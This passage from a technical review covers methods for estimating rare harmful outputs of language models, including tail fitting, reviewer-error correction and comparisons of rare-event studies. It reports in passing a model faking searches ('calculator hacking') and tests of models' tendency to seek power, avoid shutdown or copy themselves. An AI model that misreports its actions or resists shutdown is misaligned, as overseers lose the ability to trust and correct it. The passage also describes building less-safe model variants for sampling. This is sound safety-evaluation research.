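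Averaging several reviewers' ratings breaks some ties, but an average still can't exceed the top grade. It may also measure something other than severity. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 247 people in the UK about associations that language models make in stories, such as one between being Jewish and working in finance. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an association reinforces a harmful stereotype. A high average on that scale shows that people are sure the association is harmful, but not that it does a lot of harm.

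### The choice of scale can change ξ

Data with natural units can also have more than one reasonable scale. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, analysed North Sea waves by height and by the square of height, which is proportional to the drag force on an offshore structure. Both scales put the waves in the same order, but they gave different tails:

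| | Height | Height squared |
|---|---|---|
| ξ (95% interval) | −0.12 (−0.17 to −0.06) | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.19) |
| Implied upper limit | Yes | No |
| 100-year wave height (95% interval) | 14.7 m (13.6 to 16.4) | 16.3 m (14.5 to 18.9) |

The same sea has a maximum wave height according to one analysis and none according to the other, and the gap between their estimates widens for rarer waves. For a severity raised to the power λ, the researchers show that approximately

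$$\xi_{\text{new}} \approx \xi + \frac{a}{b}(\lambda-1)$$

where b is the level that one case in n exceeds and a is the scale of the excesses over it. If ξ is zero or negative, the effect disappears infinitely far into the tail, but real data never get that far. If ξ is positive, the change is permanent, and squaring the data doubles ξ. Wadsworth and colleagues treat λ as another unknown and estimate it along with the rest, which makes the uncertainty about the scale part of the answer.

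An engineer can choose between height and force on physical grounds, but there is no such basis for assigning numbers to harm grades. To compare medical AI systems, Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. They picked these weights because the ranking of systems stayed stable when the weights changed slightly. That is a sensible reason when the goal is to rank systems, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

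CVaR doesn't require estimating ξ, but it still depends on the numbers assigned to the severity ratings. Suppose model A's worst 1,000 outputs are 200 severe and 800 mild harms, while model B's are 500 moderate and 500 mild. If mild, moderate and severe harms are weighted 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 1.4 for A and 1.5 for B, so B looks worse. If the weights are 1, 8 and 24, the averages are 5.6 and 4.5, so A looks worse.

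### Alternatives to fitting a curve to grades

The safest alternative is to estimate a separate exceedance probability for each grade, using the same weights as before. This uses only the order of the grades and is unbiased if the reviewers grade correctly. However, the estimates for the highest grades are imprecise. If a tenth of the harms in each band of the three-band log are in the top grade, the best split of 3,000 reviews gives an error of about 114% for that grade, compared with 36% for all harms. The method also can't distinguish between outputs in the top grade, so the scale should include grades for disasters that nobody has seen yet.

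A scale built from *paired comparisons* has no top. Reviewers see two outputs and say which is worse, and an analyst finds the severities s that best explain their choices. In the commonly used Bradley–Terry model,

$$\Pr(i \text{ judged worse than } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

so a gap of 1 means that reviewers pick the worse output 73% of the time. The extra work is modest because only the harmful outputs need comparing, and 50 of them make at most 1,225 pairs.

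But the gaps measure how consistently people choose. Nearly everyone would say that a death is worse than a broken leg and that a thousand deaths are worse than one, so the comparisons would show that both gaps are large but not which is larger. The scale also isn't unique, because the model fits the comparisons equally well whether severity is s or e^s. If s has an exponential tail (ξ = 0) with σ = 0.5, then e^s has a heavy tail with ξ = 0.5.

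Researchers have tried using comparisons with harm ratings, though not to estimate tails. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tests whether training on comparisons helps a model predict how a particular person will rate a prompt. Its safety data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which contains 15,000 ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts chosen as likely to divide them. Predicting how people will disagree over borderline cases is quite different from ranking the most harmful ones.

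Measured consequences, such as money lost or people affected, suit a tail fit best because they have natural units and no artificial upper limit, and a doubling means the same thing anywhere on the scale. An operator whose AI agent spends users' money could take losses from transaction records. For counts of people, the discrete curve of Hitz and colleagues could fit the tail.

For most outputs, however, a reviewer sees only the text and doesn't know whether the user acted on it, so the reviewer's guess at the loss is just another rating. Different kinds of harm also need separate fits unless someone decides how to put them on a common scale. Wu and colleagues avoid that problem by telling physicians to rate only medical harm to the patient and to ignore financial harm.

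### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations for the three-band log have so far assumed that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they recognise 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly call 0.5% of harmless ones harmful. If people with these error rates reviewed the entire log, they would produce the following:

| Band | Harmful outputs | Correctly called harmful | Harmless outputs called harmful |
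|---|---|---|---|
| High (10,000 outputs) | 500 | 450 | 48 |
| Middle (90,000) | 180 | 162 | 449 |
| Low (900,000) | 90 | 81 | 4,500 |

The true harm rate is 0.077%, but the reviewed rate would be about 0.57%, roughly seven times as high. Most of the excess comes from the low band, where false alarms outnumber correct findings by more than 50 to one. A sample of 1,000 low-band reviews would contain about five false alarms, each with a weight of 900, and usually no real harm. In a tail fit, these false alarms would have more influence than all the harms from the high band.

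Epidemiologists correct for such errors with the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*. If p is the reviewed rate, r the share of harms that reviewers recognise and f their false alarm rate, then

$$\hat P=\frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

Here this gives (0.569% − 0.5%)/(0.9 − 0.005), or 0.077%, as it should. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language models acting as judges and give its approximate variance:

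$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-P)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+P^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

In their setting, n is the number of randomly drawn outputs judged. The analyst estimates f from m₀ outputs known to be harmless, and r from m₁ known to be harmful. When harms are rare, the factor P² almost eliminates the last term. In this example, about 11 known harms are enough to keep the error from r below 10%. Keeping the error from f below 10% takes about a million known harmless outputs, as many as the whole log contains.

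With 1,000 known harmless outputs, the corrected rate would be negative almost 40% of the time, even if p were known exactly. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because the false alarm rate was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which avoids impossible rates but biases the average upwards.

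The formula also can't help when a judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged no failures in one set of conversations and points out that no reweighting of its output could recover the true rate.

Using the same error rates for different models is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if the models' true error rates differ at all, the comparison is biased, and the bias grows as r − f shrinks. In one test on exam questions, the corrected comparison gave the wrong answer, with high confidence, about which of two models was more accurate. When harms are rare, even a tiny mismatch can distort the comparison. If reviewers' false alarm rate is 0.5% for one model and 0.4% for another, using 0.5% for both creates a false difference of 0.11 percentage points, which is more than the entire harm rate. The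 same problem arises between score bands, since harmless outputs with high scores probably look more harmful than those with low scores.

Having a second reviewer check every output that the first called harmful works much better than estimating f. With 1,000 reviews in each band, the second reviewer needs to read only about 60 outputs. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, requiring both to agree would cut the low band's false alarms across the full log from 4,500 to about 22. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because an ambiguous output can mislead both. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 2,250 remain.

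Expert adjudication is therefore worth the expense for these few cases, especially those with large weights. But the experts have to be very accurate. If they wrongly uphold even one false alarm in ten, the low band still has 450 false alarms against 81 real harms.

Adjudicating alarms doesn't recover the 10% of harms that the first reviewers missed. To correct for these, the operator can mix known harmful outputs into the reviewers' work, estimate the share they catch, r, and divide the final estimate by r. The hidden test cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, which would make the estimate of r too high. If r is estimated at 90% but is really 80%, the final estimate is about 11% too low, which is small compared with the sampling error.

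Reviewers can also recognise a harm but give it the wrong grade. If a log has 1,000 mild harms and 10 severe ones, and reviewers mistake 2% of the mild ones for severe, there will be 20 false severe cases, twice the number of real ones. Correcting for these errors is also harder, because a five-grade scale needs a five-by-five table of error rates instead of just r and f. Experts should therefore check the grade as well as whether the output is harmful.

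### How well people and AI judges agree on severity

Using an AI model as the reviewer would make large samples affordable, but recent studies give little reason to trust its severity grades in the tail. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an AI judge's severity scores for 100 mental health dialogues with two experts' verdicts of harmful or not harmful. Agreement was between 78% and 87%, but agreement can be high by chance when one label is common. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Because the experts gave only yes-or-no verdicts, the study can't show whether the judge's higher severity scores were right.

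AI judges also disagree with each other more about some harms than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found fairly strong agreement on violence and extremism. For operational misuse, the judges often gave the same label, but mostly because one label was much more common than the others.

In the most encouraging result, Wu and colleagues' automated grader agreed with physicians (κ = 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.78) on whether an answer included a particular medical action. The physicians had already set the severity of each action, so the result doesn't show that an AI can judge severity. The physicians' own reported agreement of 95.5% on the nine-point scale uses a loose standard, because it counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm for an omitted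 action.

*StereoTales* has the best direct comparison of grades, because people and 23 language models rated the same 1,580 associations on the same five-point scale. The rank correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.62. The models agreed with each other more than people did, but they shared some biases. They rated stereotypes about age, religion and immigration status lower than people did, and those about gender higher. Averaging many models' ratings therefore reduces random error but leaves these biases in place.

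The models also gave the highest grade less often than people did, in 1.7% of ratings compared with 5.2%, though both gave the lowest grade about 14% of the time. This difference matters little if the AI rating is used only to choose what humans review, because only the order of the scores counts. If the AI rating replaces human review, a similar gap could make the worst harms look about a third as common as people would judge them to be.

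## What rare-event studies of language models have measured

Researchers have been estimating rare behaviours of language models since about 2024, nearly always with automated judges instead of human reviewers. The studies differ in what they treat as random. Some fix a query and estimate how often the model's varying answers are harmful, while others vary the queries. In a log of real traffic, both the queries and the answers vary.

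*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, an early study by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, compared importance sampling with extrapolation. They fed small models random strings of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and estimated how often a particular token would come next. The true probabilities, which they found by taking far more samples, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each method to about 65,000 model runs, so plain sampling would almost never produce the event.

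Importance sampling drew inputs that made the token more likely and weighted them to correct for this. The extrapolation methods fitted a distribution to values inside the model and estimated the probability from its tail. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. The extrapolation methods didn't use a generalized Pareto curve, so we can't infer much about peaks over threshold from these results. ARC also notes that extrapolation can work when nobody can find an example of the event, whereas importance sampling needs examples to weight.

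The ground truth in this study was exact because checking whether a token appeared takes no judgment. Studies of real harms rely on someone judging whether an output is harmful, and those judgments can be wrong.

### Harmful answers to a fixed query

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. They used 313 harmful queries and five open-weight models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

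Their importance sampling draws answers from a less safe variant of the model, which they make by altering its internal activations. For a query c, the estimated chance of harm is

$$\hat Q(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}$$

where h is 1 if the judge calls answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and q is the variant's. Anyone with access to both models can calculate p and q exactly. The variant plays the part of the cheap score, and the judge that of the reviewer.

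Each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so it can become enormous. The researchers mix the original model into the variant at every token. If the original has a 10% share, no token's ratio can exceed 10, but a 50-token answer could in principle have a weight of 10^50. Renganathan and Booth's mixture, which chooses one source for a whole draw, would limit the weight to 10. Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the original model take over partway through an answer, after which every ratio is 1.

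The method matched the estimates from counting while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of harm of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from the original model would include a harmful one only 5% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, with a larger advantage for the rarer of the two.

The comparison becomes unreliable below about 1 in 10,000, because the researchers counted harms in only 10,000 answers per query and left out queries with no harms. If the true chance of harm is 1 in 100,000, about 90% of queries would be left out, and counting would give an estimate of at least 1 in 10,000 for the rest. A perfect importance sampling estimate would then look at least ten times too low. For one query to Phi-4, the method gave a probability of 5 in a trillion. That figure is too small to check by counting,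 and it might be so low only because the variant rarely gave the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 would give.

An estimate for one query is also a poor guide to similar queries. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one query to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of harm rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst rewrite.

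They then used 30% of these 7,725 rewrites to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries with a chance of harm no higher than τ, the predicted probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the split was random. Nearly every query in the second group had other rewrites of the same question in the first. The formula also uses the observed distribution without a fitted tail, so it gives a probability of zero for any τ above the largest value in the test set. Angell and colleagues mention extreme value theory but don't combine their weighted estimates with a tail fit.

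Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, checked their estimates on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For one group of events, the appearance of particular tokens in the output, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, importance sampling from an altered model was on average over 800 times as efficient as counting occurrences, even including the computation needed to build that model. But with 128 draws per estimate from the small model GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16.

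They also point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behaviour before they can start. A harm scorer trained on known cases has the same limitation.

Other researchers avoid using an altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model but devotes more of its sampling to partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a random walk through complete answers, using a score to favour rare ones. Yang and colleagues tried that approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 and found none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the token problem that Wu and Hilton posed by approaching the event through intermediate levels inside the model. All these methods generate new outputs,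 so they can't find harms already in a log.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Of the four main studies, only Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* fits a tail. For each query, the researchers calculate the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour. They then forecast the largest p among far more queries than they tested.

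They first convert each p to a score with no upper limit, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

The slope a is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast for the worst of n queries:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

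A straight line here means an exponential tail, so the method is close to peaks-over-threshold fitting with the shape parameter ξ fixed at 0 and the threshold just below the tenth-highest score.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^(−10), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−6). Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.6. The forecast is therefore 10^(−3.6), or about 1 in 4,000, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 145 for the worst of 100,000. With only ten points, the slope can easily be wrong by a third. If each step in ψ is a third smaller or larger, the forecast for 100,000 queries becomes 1 in 1,100 or 1 in 35.

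For the main test, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets. The table compares the average error of these forecasts, in orders of magnitude, with the error from fitting a single log-normal curve to all the queries.

| Forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
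|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Fitting only the tail clearly worked better, but an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The tail fit underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Using 1,000 test queries instead of 100 reduced the tail fit's average error from about 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

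Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes a single run of the model to calculate. A harmful answer in different words didn't count. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for the keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The researchers also tested how system prompts affected a model's choices in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by about 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

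The forecasts can fail because a small test set may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. The fit also uses only ten values, so it depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the set. Anthropic tested the forecasts only on larger samples of the same kind of query, but real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt to a model's refusals. Forecasting a deployment with billions of queries would also mean extrapolating much further than the largest forecasts did, which went from 100 queries to 90,000.

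This study is the best evidence so far that tail extrapolation can be useful for language models. But an elicitation probability, unlike a reviewer's grade, is a continuous number with a natural meaning, and it measures how likely a harm is rather than how severe. The study also used a random sample of queries with equal weights, so it doesn't test how a few very large weights would affect the fit.

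### Reaching a rare event in steps

Eshra and colleagues measure severity directly, by how long a response is or how much it repeats itself. A runaway response wastes computing time, and a program can measure its length exactly. For the open-weight models, they always take the most likely response, so only the prompts are random.

They use *subset simulation*, which *SCARCE* (2026) describes as a long-established method in structural engineering. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. If F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and F is the event of interest, then

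$$\Pr(F)=\Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F\mid F_{m-1})$$

The procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts and measure the severity of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe responses, and use the lowest severity among them as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the response below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
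4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target severity.
5. Multiply the shares that passed each threshold.

For Qwen3-14B, the first two thresholds were 440 and 645 tokens. About 331 of the next 1,000 responses then reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%. This took 2,800 responses. Counting would need about 15,000 responses for the same accuracy if the changed prompts in step 3 were independent. They aren't, so the actual reduction is less than fivefold. The reduction is larger for rarer events.

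The prompts don't resemble ordinary requests, because a list of random numbers selects their 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small language model. Changing the small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. With the same prompts for every model, the chance of a 20,000-token response ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3-14B to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The researchers say that readers should treat the probabilities as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A developer could use them to compare models, but not to predict how often users will get runaway responses.

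Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort had an estimated chance of about 1 in 4,300 of producing a response of at least 6,000 tokens. The researchers compared the method with counting in four cases, and in each the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from counting. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events, and they warn that ties in severity can bias the estimates.

Their Qwen3-14B figures show how badly a tail fit could have failed. One response in 10 exceeded 440 tokens, one in 100 exceeded 645, and one in 300 reached 20,000, presumably because most responses end normally while a few get stuck in a loop. An exponential tail extended from the first two points would put the one-in-300 length at about 740 tokens, and even a very heavy tail, with ξ = 1, would put it at only about 1,100. The runaway responses are a second kind of harm, like the rare weapon instructions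 among insults in the earlier example, and the ordinary responses contain no sign of them.

The study also couldn't have fitted a tail above 20,000 tokens, because it cut responses off at 20,003. Nearly all the runaway responses therefore have the same recorded length, even though length is effectively continuous. Fitting their tail would require letting responses run much longer.

Subset simulation would be hard to use with human review. People would have to rate all 2,800 responses in the Qwen example, which would take about 93 hours at two minutes each, and each round would have to wait for the previous one. An operator could use the scorer for the early rounds and people only for the last, as Peherstorfer and colleagues do with surrogates. But if the scorer missed one kind of harm, the early rounds would move the sampling away from it.

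### Counting harms in replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues come closest to measuring what users experience. They replay recent ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next response, so both the conversations and the responses vary as they do in real use. GPT-5 Thinking grades a uniform sample of the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, without a separate scorer choosing which ones to grade. After the model is released, GPT-5 Thinking grades real traffic in the same way to measure the actual rates.

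OpenAI reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. When the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

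The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", where a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the later rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the replay system and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect replay system, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Weights can't correct for such differences, because they only adjust for how responses were chosen for grading.

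Small counts make forecasts noisy even above the method's limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages. The forecast for extremist content was 1.3 per 100,000, probably based on two or three flagged responses, and the later rate was 4.6 per 100,000. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers set a detection threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000, or about 20 cases in a sample of 700,000 conversations. They assumed their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times.

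Any errors the graders make affect both the forecasts and the later rates. But people could check the flagged responses with little effort. For self-harm, the graders flagged 3.7 responses per 100,000 in real traffic, or only about 26 in a sample of 700,000 conversations.

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. To reach rarer harms, the researchers suggest sampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then correcting for the bias this introduces. They leave this step, which would be the first half of the combined method, for future work.

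Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) replayed about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often five OpenAI models would show 19 kinds of misbehaviour. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in the replays at close to its real rate.

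By the rule of three, 100,000 conversations can reliably reveal only behaviours with a rate of at least about 0.003%. The prediction errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours related to tools and longer tasks as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which these behaviours could arise, and no method of choosing or weighting the conversations could make up for that.

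### No study has combined the steps

No published study appears to have used an automated score to select outputs from a log, had people rate their severity and then fitted a tail to the ratings. Several have done part of this. Liu and colleagues used an automated score to choose answers for human labelling, but they estimated averages. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues also use risk scores to choose what to label, but a language model does the labelling and they estimate prevalence. Zhou fitted tails to automated scores without any human review. The ship-motion study combined selection with a tail fit, but its data came from two computer codes.

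*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a study that used an automated scanner to look for flaws in records of AI agents at work. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to have people grade 25 records the scanner had flagged and 25 it hadn't. Even with this selection, they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught had wide uncertainty intervals.

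Two other studies estimate averages rather than tails, but could help with planning the reviews. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews an evaluation needs when a language model has already rated everything. Its method reduces the number of reviews most when the model predicts human ratings well for some groups of items and poorly for others. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets evaluators check results as they arrive and stop at any time without invalidating their intervals, which would avoid one of the stopping problems described earlier.

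The table compares the four main studies with score-guided human review, using the three-band log for the last row.

| Study | What varies | Guide to the rare cases | What counts as truth | Rarest rate it could resolve | Tail fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to a fixed query | A less safe variant of the model | Automated judge | About 1 in 10,000 answers | No |
| Anthropic | Queries | None | Mostly the model's probability of a fixed text | The worst of 90,000 queries | Yes, to the chance of harm |
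| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Severity of milder responses | Measured length or repetition | About 1 in 4,300 prompts | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Conversations and responses | None | Automated grader | About 1 in 200,000 messages | No |
| Score-guided human review | Which outputs people review | Cheap score | Human reviewers | 1 in 1,300 outputs, with a 36% error from 3,000 reviews | Needs about 8,000 reviews |

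The automated studies could make far more judgements than a team of reviewers could. Even with importance sampling, 500 answers to each of 313 queries require more than 150,000 judgements, which would take people about 5,200 hours at two minutes each. Needing fewer samples in these studies therefore doesn't show that human review of rare harms is practical.

A developer could test the combined method without that expense by having a strong model grade every output in a large log on a continuous scale. The developer could then hide the grades and try to estimate their tail from a few thousand outputs chosen by a weaker scorer. Repeating this many times would show how often the intervals contain the true value and how serious the misses are, but not whether the strong model's grades measure harm.
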